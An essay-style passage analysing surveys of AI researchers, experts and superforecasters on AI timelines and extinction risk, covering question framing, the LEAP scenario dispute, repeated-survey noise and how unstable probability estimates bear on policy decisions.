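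Suppose someone believes the risk is 1%, but gives an even split between the possible outcomes one fifth of the weight in their answer. They would say 4.8% when asked about five outcomes (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%) and 10.8% when asked about a single event (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%). The model fits the direction of the difference, but other features of the questions could also explain it. The five-outcome question made people think about good futures too, while the extinction question came at the end, when some had just spent several minutes on the dangers of AI.

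Researchers could test the model by splitting "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes" for a random half of respondents. If the two parts together received much more probability than the undivided category, the list of categories would be affecting the answers.

The outcome categories also determine which event an estimate covers. AI Impacts acknowledges that its questions don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. The word "extinction" may also bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. The XPT asked about extinction alone, so its 3% figure for AI experts and ESPAI's 5% are estimates of different events.

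Asking about a different outcome can also change how much two groups seem to disagree. The XPT's experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and its superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, they gave 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction but about twice theirs for catastrophe.

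In a later project that Rodriguez and Harris discuss with Karger, the institute brought together 22 people with very different views on AI. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including a halving of the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. The two questions cover different outcomes and periods, so the change in the estimates isn't a framing effect. But a reader who saw only the first pair of numbers would think the groups disagreed much more than a reader who saw only the second.

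The skeptics' answers suggest that time limits can matter a great deal, but in ESPAI, adding "within the next 100 years" reduced the share of researchers who gave at least 10% by only six percentage points. Either most of those researchers expect any disaster to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit. A version with a 20-year limit would help to show which.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

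LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 described each scenario in detail. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. It can also make a three-minute song as good as one from a major label, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. But AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems.

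In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objects that the lowest scenario already requires a lot of progress. Someone who expects AI to stall has no matching option, and calling the lowest scenario "slow" may raise other people's idea of normal progress. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one with little or no progress.

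Connacher Murphy, one of the LEAP report's authors, replied that panelists choose the scenario that matches best, so "slow" includes anything slower. Murphy thought the panelists could understand this, and said that some people believed AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Adding more scenarios would also make a long survey longer, and other LEAP questions allow for much less progress. This answers the complaint that people who expect stagnation have nothing to choose, but not the one about anchoring. People can understand the options and still be influenced by them, even if the scenarios are accurate.

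The average forecasts were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. A commenter argued that if the slow scenario had seemed wildly ambitious to panelists, they would have given it more weight. Bouchard replied that you can't tell from the answers to one version how people would have answered another, just as you can't tell from a drug trial without a control group whether the drug works. Bouchard is right, because the large middle share could reflect either what panelists expected or the appeal of the middle option.

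The institute also made the mistake, described earlier, of reporting a predicted share of panelists, 23%, as a probability. The blogger titotal explains the difference using the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The next table uses similar numbers and assumes that the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise.

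| What the forecaster is asked for | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 23% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| Share of the panel choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

LEAP used squared error, so the best forecast was the average of the possible results (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Under absolute error, it would have been the median, which here is the more likely result. Probably few panelists worked this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios. One said afterward that they had misread the question as asking how likely a scenario was to get the most votes. We therefore can't tell which question panelists were answering with the 23%.

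After titotal and Bouchard raised the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't change how panelists understood the question when they answered.

The institute still defended asking about the panel because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. Karger added that the method separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what they expect their colleagues to say. It probably does so only in part. In the XPT, people who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range risk estimates, which suggests that their own views influenced their guesses about others. Karger also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal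 agreed that the mistake doesn't undermine them.

titotal recommends asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario. Separate questions would then ask which scenario the panel is most likely to choose, and how many panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. Only the first answer would be impossible to score, and it is also the one most readers want.

None of this would remove a possible anchor in the slow scenario. Murphy said that LEAP includes tests of framing and that the institute would share the results. For this question, the most useful test would give a random half of the panel an extra scenario in which AI barely improves. If the slow scenario is an anchor, the panelists who see the extra scenario should also give lower forecasts on later LEAP questions, such as those about specific benchmarks.

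## AI surveys repeated over time

Changing a question's wording can move forecast dates by decades, so surveys from different years are comparable only if their questions stay the same. AI Impacts has kept ESPAI's questions almost identical since 2016, and the survey's samples are large enough to average out most random variation. A large change between two of these surveys should therefore come from new evidence or from a change in who answered.

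### New samples of researchers

The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, which covers every task) and of full automation of labor (FAOL, which covers every job).

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
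| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Researchers' predicted date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait became shorter, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) points out. If they had still expected to wait 45 years, as in 2016, they would have said 2067. However, a steady date doesn't by itself show that researchers had become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

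The FAOL date moved 28 years later over the same period, but this probably reflects a fairly small change in opinion. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, the average probability of FAOL takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%. Because the curve is so flat, lowering everyone's probabilities by five percentage points would delay the 50% date by at least a decade. The same change would move the HLMI date much less, because the HLMI curve rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years.

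Both dates then moved much earlier in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, and found that chance would rarely produce such large differences (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL). The change also seems larger than the effect of question form, since even the fixed-years group, which gives later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

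Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. The proportional change may still be similar to that for HLMI, where the wait fell by about a third. If a task was eight years away in mid-2022 and its date then moved one year earlier, the wait in October 2023 would be under six years, a fall of almost a third.

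Compared with 2016, however, the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about that year, and earlier dates for only three. Researchers may have been too optimistic in 2016, but the method also contributes to the shift. AI Impacts kept every task on the list, including any that machines could arguably already do. The curves fitted to the answers start at 0% on the day of the survey, so even a task that machines have mastered gets a future date, and that date moves later with every survey.

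AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey with the words "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests expected dates moved earlier again.

### Whether different people explain the change

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it also invited authors from four other publication venues. Widening the pool could have changed the results even if no one had changed their mind, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

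The mix of respondents can also change within a venue. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than those who took it in North America, and according to AI Impacts, they were 84% as likely as others to answer the 2023 survey. Such differences probably have little effect on the combined date. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, an Asian first degree was associated with an expected wait about 38% shorter. At that rate, raising the share of these researchers by ten percentage points would shorten a 37-year forecast by less than two years, compared with the actual change of 13 years.

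Unmeasured differences between the respondents to each survey are harder to rule out. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't respond, and people who became excited or alarmed about AI after ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer than before. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which limits this effect among people worried about risk but not among people interested in progress. New evidence is still the most likely explanation for most of the change, because participation would have to shift a great deal to produce it.

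### A steady median and a falling mean

Estimates of very bad outcomes did not follow the same pattern as the dates. The next table shows the probability researchers gave to HLMI having "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. The 2019 figures are from *Forecasting AI Progress*, where most respondents saw a definition of HLMI that was easier to meet.

| Survey | Median | Mean |
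|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – |
| 2019 | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% |

ESPAI's median didn't change in seven years, but its mean fell by five percentage points between 2022 and 2023. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 20 points, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than two points between samples this large.

A mean can fall this much without changing the median if the highest answers become less common. For example, if one respondent in ten said 10% instead of 60%, the mean would fall by five points, but the median would stay at 5% because both answers are above it. So a smaller share of researchers probably gave very high probabilities in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, or the larger sample may have included proportionally fewer very worried people.

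This happened while researchers were moving their forecasts for HLMI 13 years earlier. An expert who thinks faster progress leaves less time for safety work would normally become more worried, while one who took the public debate of 2023 as a sign that governments would act might become less worried. Answers to ESPAI's questions about what happens after HLMI support the idea that many researchers revised the date without revising their other expectations. In all three surveys, the median chance that progress would become dramatically faster was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years.

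### The same researchers after three years

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked all 352 people who had responded in 2016 about HLMI again, in the same words. They could match the old and new forecasts of 49 people. This group's combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the wait, counted from each survey, rose from 46 to 57 years. The change was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), but with so few people, that doesn't mean opinions were stable.

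Each person also received the same question form as before, and the two forms gave different results.

| Question form | Quantity | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities (27 people) | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Fixed years (22 people) | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
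| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The fixed-probabilities group showed no consistent change (p = 0.86). In the fixed-years group, the medians fell by at least half (p = 0.026), so nearly all of the move to 2076 came from 22 people. That result is borderline, because with two tests the smaller p-value should be below 0.025. The same news reached both groups, and it would be odd if it made people more skeptical only when they answered in percentages, so chance is a better explanation for much of the difference.

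The people who answered twice were also not typical. Only 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't respond again. The same analysis of the whole 2016 sample gave 2058, four years earlier than for the people who stayed in the panel. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060. Researchers would seem to have become more skeptical if we looked only at the panel, but not if we looked only at the new sample.

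The forecasts for narrower tasks differed even more. New respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 tasks, including writing a bestselling novel, for which the date moved from 2059 to 2034. In the panel, people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form gave later dates than they had in 2016 (p = 0.04). The stricter wording of the 2019 question may partly explain this, since it should lead to later dates. New respondents saw that wording too, but the nearer years offered to half of them probably made their dates earlier.

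### How closely individual answers agreed

A group average can't show how consistent each researcher was, but Zhang and colleagues report figures on the impact of HLMI that allow a rough estimate. They scored each person's answer from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), weighting the outcomes by the probabilities that person gave them. The average for the 68 people who answered this question in both years barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47.

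The standard error of the average change was 0.092. Multiplying this by the square root of 68 gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 points for the individual changes. The same calculation for the 2016 answers gives a standard deviation of 0.71 between researchers. A researcher's answer therefore typically changed over three years by about as much as it differed from the average answer. If the changes were normally distributed, half of the group would have moved by more than 0.5 points on a four-point range.

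These numbers also give a rough test-retest correlation. If answers were equally spread out in both years, the variance of the changes (0.58) equals twice the variance of the answers (2 × 0.50) times one minus the correlation. The correlation is then about 0.43, much lower than Ashton's average of 0.78 for professionals in their everyday work. Three years of news must account for some of the changes, but important news would probably have moved the average too, unless it made about as many people more hopeful as more worried.

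### Four months of argument in the XPT

XPT participants made their first forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, where experts and superforecasters eventually worked together. Although participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in its report on the tournament that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

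If each group had treated the other as equally well informed, their estimates should have converged. The estimates may have stayed apart because participants anchored on their own numbers, which they had written down and then spent months defending. But many AI experts and superforecasters would have known the main arguments about AI risk before the tournament, and they had no reason to revise when someone repeated an argument they had already considered. Their small revisions are therefore only weak evidence of stubbornness, and also only weak evidence of reliability, because participants could see their earlier answers.

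### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP is a better test because more people answered both times, with a gap of nine months. In summer 2025, panelists estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch"). Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated each person's average level. It asked them again in April and May 2026, the first time it had repeated a LEAP question.

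| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "decade" to "century". The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. This happened without organized debate, which had failed to bring the two groups together in the XPT. News may be more persuasive than arguments, though this question was also much less contentious than extinction risk.

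Individual answers changed far more than the averages. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels, more than four times the average rise among experts. With 264 people, the standard error of the average change would be only about 0.05 levels. Random variation can therefore explain many of the large individual changes, but not the rise in the average.

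The large changes were also nearly balanced. About 40 people rose by more than one level and 29 fell by more than one. If each direction were equally likely, a gap of that size would occur more than one time in five. If these people moved by an average of 1.5 levels, whether up or down, their changes raised the panel's average by only 0.06. Most of the increase must then have come from smaller changes by many people. We would expect this if news had moved most of the panel up slightly, while noise moved individuals in both directions.

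But changes in both directions don't prove that the forecasts were noisy. Panelists work in different fields and learn different things, so an economist who saw companies struggling to use AI might lower their forecast in the same month that a programmer raised theirs. Even people who read the same news can reasonably move toward each other if they started far apart, because evidence for level 8 should lower a forecast of 9.5 and raise one of 6. Noise produces a similar pattern, since people who gave unusually high answers by chance will tend to give lower ones the next time.

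A third survey could help distinguish these explanations. If the changes were all independent random errors around a stable opinion, someone who rose by 1.5 levels between the first two surveys would on average fall back by half, or 0.75 levels, in the third. If the change came from evidence that the person had interpreted well, the new answer should on average stay where it was. The institute could also estimate the noise directly by asking some panelists again after two weeks, when little has happened. Probabilities spread over ten levels are harder to remember than a single number, so this question suits a short gap better than most.

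### A baseline for repeated risk estimates

LEAP has also asked about catastrophic risk, and the institute could repeat those questions. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

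Asking for both numbers makes a later revision easier to interpret. An expert who considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk at 4% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). If the expert later raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the overall risk rises to 6%, even though the expert's opinion about the danger of each scenario hasn't changed. If a survey asked only for the overall risk, its readers couldn't tell this revision from a new worry about AI safety.

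### Before and after o3

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about AI progress that the website AI Digest ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025, including the score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, partway through the survey, which created a rough natural experiment. The best model had solved 2% of the FrontierMath problems before the announcement, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3.

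Forecasts submitted after the o3 announcement were generally more optimistic about progress, and the change was largest for FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, reports that the median forecast before the announcement was "around 30% below" the final result of 40.7%, and the median afterward was about 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier median. The median therefore rose from about 11% to about 51%.

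About 22 points of this 40-point rise came from the higher starting score, and the other 18 from respondents expecting faster progress afterward. Before o3, the median respondent expected a gain of 9 points by the end of 2025, and after it a gain of 27. The actual gain from 24% was about 17 points, so respondents were right to raise their forecasts a great deal but raised them about 10 points too far.

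OpenAI's announced figure for o3 may have misled respondents. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the final score, later got a best result for o3 closer to 19%. A forecaster who trusted OpenAI's figure and expected the right amount of further progress would still have given too high a forecast, so the result doesn't show that respondents generally overreact to news.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Different people answered before and after the announcement, and those who answered later may have had different opinions from the start. The organizers also added o3's scores to the survey's background information partway through, so later respondents had both the news and a new number that could anchor their estimates. A cleaner design would have been to survey the early respondents again in January and show the new scores to only a random half of them.

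### Forecasts with known outcomes

The AI Digest survey also shows how well people predicted a year of AI progress. The table combines forecasts made before and after o3 was announced. Its second column shows the value before the announcement, and its last column shows how many respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Ranges containing the outcome |
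|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
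| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The average of the last column is 77%, close to the 80% that well-calibrated people should achieve over many questions. But these respondents expected fast progress, with half thinking HLMI would arrive by 2030, so their record is weak evidence about typical AI researchers. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly worse than the rest, though the difference was well within what chance could produce.

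Respondents' largest error was on revenue, and outdated information explains about half of it. The starting value used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the three companies' combined revenue at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8 times. Outdated information also affected the Cybench forecast. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. This accounts for half of the 20-point error if respondents would have added the same gain to the higher score.

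Other forecasts were further off. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did so in July 2025. In an October 2026 comparison, Benjamin Todd found the largest errors among superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he had predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

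Earlier forecasts had not underestimated AI progress overall. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, but only two were. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one was reached. Both differences were well within chance. The recent underestimates may therefore reflect an unusually fast period more than a lasting tendency to expect too little, especially since the same advances in AI caused many of the errors at once.

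### A low first estimate or a slow revision

An error in a single forecast can't show that someone updates too slowly. Suppose two people predict in January that AI will score 30% on a test by December. In June, a new model makes 60% the best forecast, and 60% is also the final score. One person moves to 60% in June, and the other to 45%. Only the second person updated too slowly, but both January forecasts were wrong by 30 percentage points.

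Most of the evidence that experts expected too little consists of first forecasts like these. The Olympiad forecasts of 2022 were too late, but we can't tell from them what the same people would have predicted in 2024. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Within three weeks, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, or 84% of the predicted increase. The experts' first forecasts were probably too low, but we would need their next ones to know whether they also adjusted too little.

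Forecasts for two milestones in the ESPAI and 2019 surveys come closer to a record of revisions. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033. The 2019 sample gave a date of 2024, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. Researchers seem to have underestimated progress at first, by nearly 14 years, and the large revision that followed removed only about ten of those years. For a competition in the video game Angry Birds, the expected date moved from 2020 to 2022, and no system had won by the time Zhang and colleagues published their results. The second sample was right to expect a later date, but its date was still too early. In both cases, different people answered the second time, and the wording had changed.

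Some individuals have published their revisions. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In August 2022 Cotra moved this to about 2040, which cut the median wait from 30 years to 18. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Part of that rise may have been a correction of the inconsistency Carlsmith later identified in the first number, rather than a response to news.

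Both revisions came before ChatGPT, while the average date in ESPAI's 2022 survey was still 2060. So at least some people who studied the question closely made large revisions before the average researcher did. But forecasters are more likely to publish an update when they have changed their minds, and readers are more likely to remember forecasters who revised in the direction events later took. So two cases can't show that specialists in AI forecasting generally update faster than AI researchers.

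The direction of the survey averages is more suggestive. In 2023, and apparently again in 2024, forecast HLMI dates moved earlier, and in 2026 LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact. By Nordhaus's test, repeated moves in the same direction are a sign of slow adjustment. But three revisions could reflect a run of surprising news, and as the economic forecasts showed, an average can move slowly even when individual forecasters don't.

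Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by comparing revisions with remaining errors, as economists have done, for people who forecast the same questions repeatedly over a year or two. If outcomes exceed the latest forecasts by about the same amount whether or not people had revised them, the estimates are simply too low. If the remaining error is larger after larger upward revisions, people are also revising too slowly. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new 2026 survey with AI Digest. Inviting the same respondents back halfway through each year would provide the necessary data if the questions covered enough subjects that one surprising model couldn't determine most of the outcomes.

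## Using unstable estimates in strategy

A change in an estimate matters to a decision only if it changes which choice is best. Suppose a government can spend $3 billion on a safety measure that would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The measure is worth funding if the probability of the catastrophe is above 3%. If an expert's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the government should fund the measure either way, but a much smaller change, from 4% to 2%, reverses the decision because it crosses the 3% threshold.

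Now suppose the evidence supports a risk of 5%, but because of occasion noise an expert is equally likely to say 2% or 8%. Paying costs 3 units and not paying costs 5 on average, so the government should pay. If it relies on a single answer, it will pay after hearing 8% but not after hearing 2%. It will therefore wrongly decline to pay half the time, at an average cost of 2 units each time. This makes its average loss 1 unit, a third of the measure's price. Averaging several independent answers quickly reduces the loss.

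| Independent answers averaged | Chance of the wrong decision | Average loss (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.06 |

Random error also does limited damage because wrong decisions are most likely when the risk is close to 3%, where the two choices are about equally good. If the expert's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a decision-maker relying on one answer would lose at most about half a unit on average, whatever the true risk.

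The way researchers ask the question can have a much larger effect. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median risk of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. At 5%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 5 units and costs 3. At 1 in 15 million, it prevents an expected loss of only 0.000007 units, so it costs about 450,000 times more than it saves. Averaging the two answers doesn't help much, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.006%.

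The threshold is often uncertain too. If the measure removes only a tenth of the risk, the risk must be above 30% for the measure to be worth buying. A government may know what a measure costs but not how well it works, and it can't learn that from a survey about the overall risk.

### Precise answers to one wording

Averaging *n* independent answers divides the standard deviation of the random error by the square root of *n*, but it doesn't reduce a shift that the question's wording causes in everyone's answers. In the next table, each person's random error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the wording raises all answers by 4 points.

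| Respondents | Random error in the average | Shift from the wording | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 4 points | 20.4 points |
| 25 | 4 points | 4 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 4 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4 points | 4.0 points |

With 10,000 respondents, the usual 95% confidence interval would extend only 0.4 points on either side of the average, even though the average is 4 points too high. The interval accounts for differences between samples asked the same question, but not for the effect of asking a different question.

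Researchers can reduce wording error by dividing the sample among several wordings. If each of four wordings independently shifts the estimate, typically by 4 points up or down, averaging over them halves the wording error. With 1,000 respondents, the typical total error is then 2.1 points. But this works only if the shifts partly cancel out. ESPAI's three extinction questions all ask for a percentage, so if percentages lead people to overstate small risks, averaging the three would not remove that error. A government that wants to know whether the risk is above 3% would learn more from adding a second answer scale than from adding thousands of respondents.

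### Whether governments should use the numbers at all

Some researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) at Princeton, think governments should ignore probabilities of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a guide for private companies. But they argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, especially when the costs fall mainly on some of them. A ban on releasing open AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies who would benefit from them.

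Insurers can justify their estimates with records of past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, because they aren't evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, but they can estimate how often such impacts occur from thousands of small impacts and the relation between size and frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

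That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and the XPT's forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A good track record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because someone who predicts elections well may be no better than anyone else at predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can hide exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

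This number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Exaggeration can therefore be detected for many ordinary rare events, but not for AI extinction, because nobody can collect hundreds of comparable cases. This makes the lack of such cases the stronger part of the argument.

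Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging can't remove a bias that most of the group shares. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range.

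The last argument is weaker than the others. An expert who gives equal weight to a risk of 1% and a risk of 1 in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That average is close to the high end, but it is the right number to compare with a threshold because expected loss depends on the average probability.

### Why decisions imply probabilities anyway

A government that refuses to buy the 3-unit measure is acting as if the risk is below 3%, even if no official states a number. AI Impacts made this argument in 2025, describing policy decisions as implicit "big bets on guesses about the future". Its survey lead thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unacknowledged guesses. But she also advises treating the survey's answers as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis rather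 than acting on the exact numbers.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends numerical probabilities as a clear way to express a judgment. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he imagines experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050. Space agencies might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" could describe both. Alexander puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. He agrees that people should trust such estimates less than estimates about politics, but doesn't think this is a reason to use vaguer words instead.

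Alexander also thinks a probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows. The right estimate for heads on the next flip is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin of unknown bias, if every degree of bias is equally likely. But the second estimate is less stable. After one head, it should rise to 67%, while the estimate for the fair coin should stay at 50%. A planner who can wait for more evidence needs to know how much that evidence could change an expert's estimate.

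A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know what would increase it. Their partial answer, in a footnote, is that people who want to restrict freedom because of high estimates carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for a government, but it only concerns who has to justify a policy and doesn't show that the risk is low.

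The argument continued in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Even as a guess, 10–20% from someone who knows the field is a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor basis for choosing between a measure worth taking if the chance is above 8% and one worth taking if it is above 12%.

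### What people lose by rounding

Vague language can mislead decision-makers. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favorable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this example to introduce a test of how much accuracy is lost when estimates are expressed in vague language.

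They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from the US intelligence community's geopolitical tournaments. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider range, as if the forecaster had chosen from a short list of phrases, and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the score became on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
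|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

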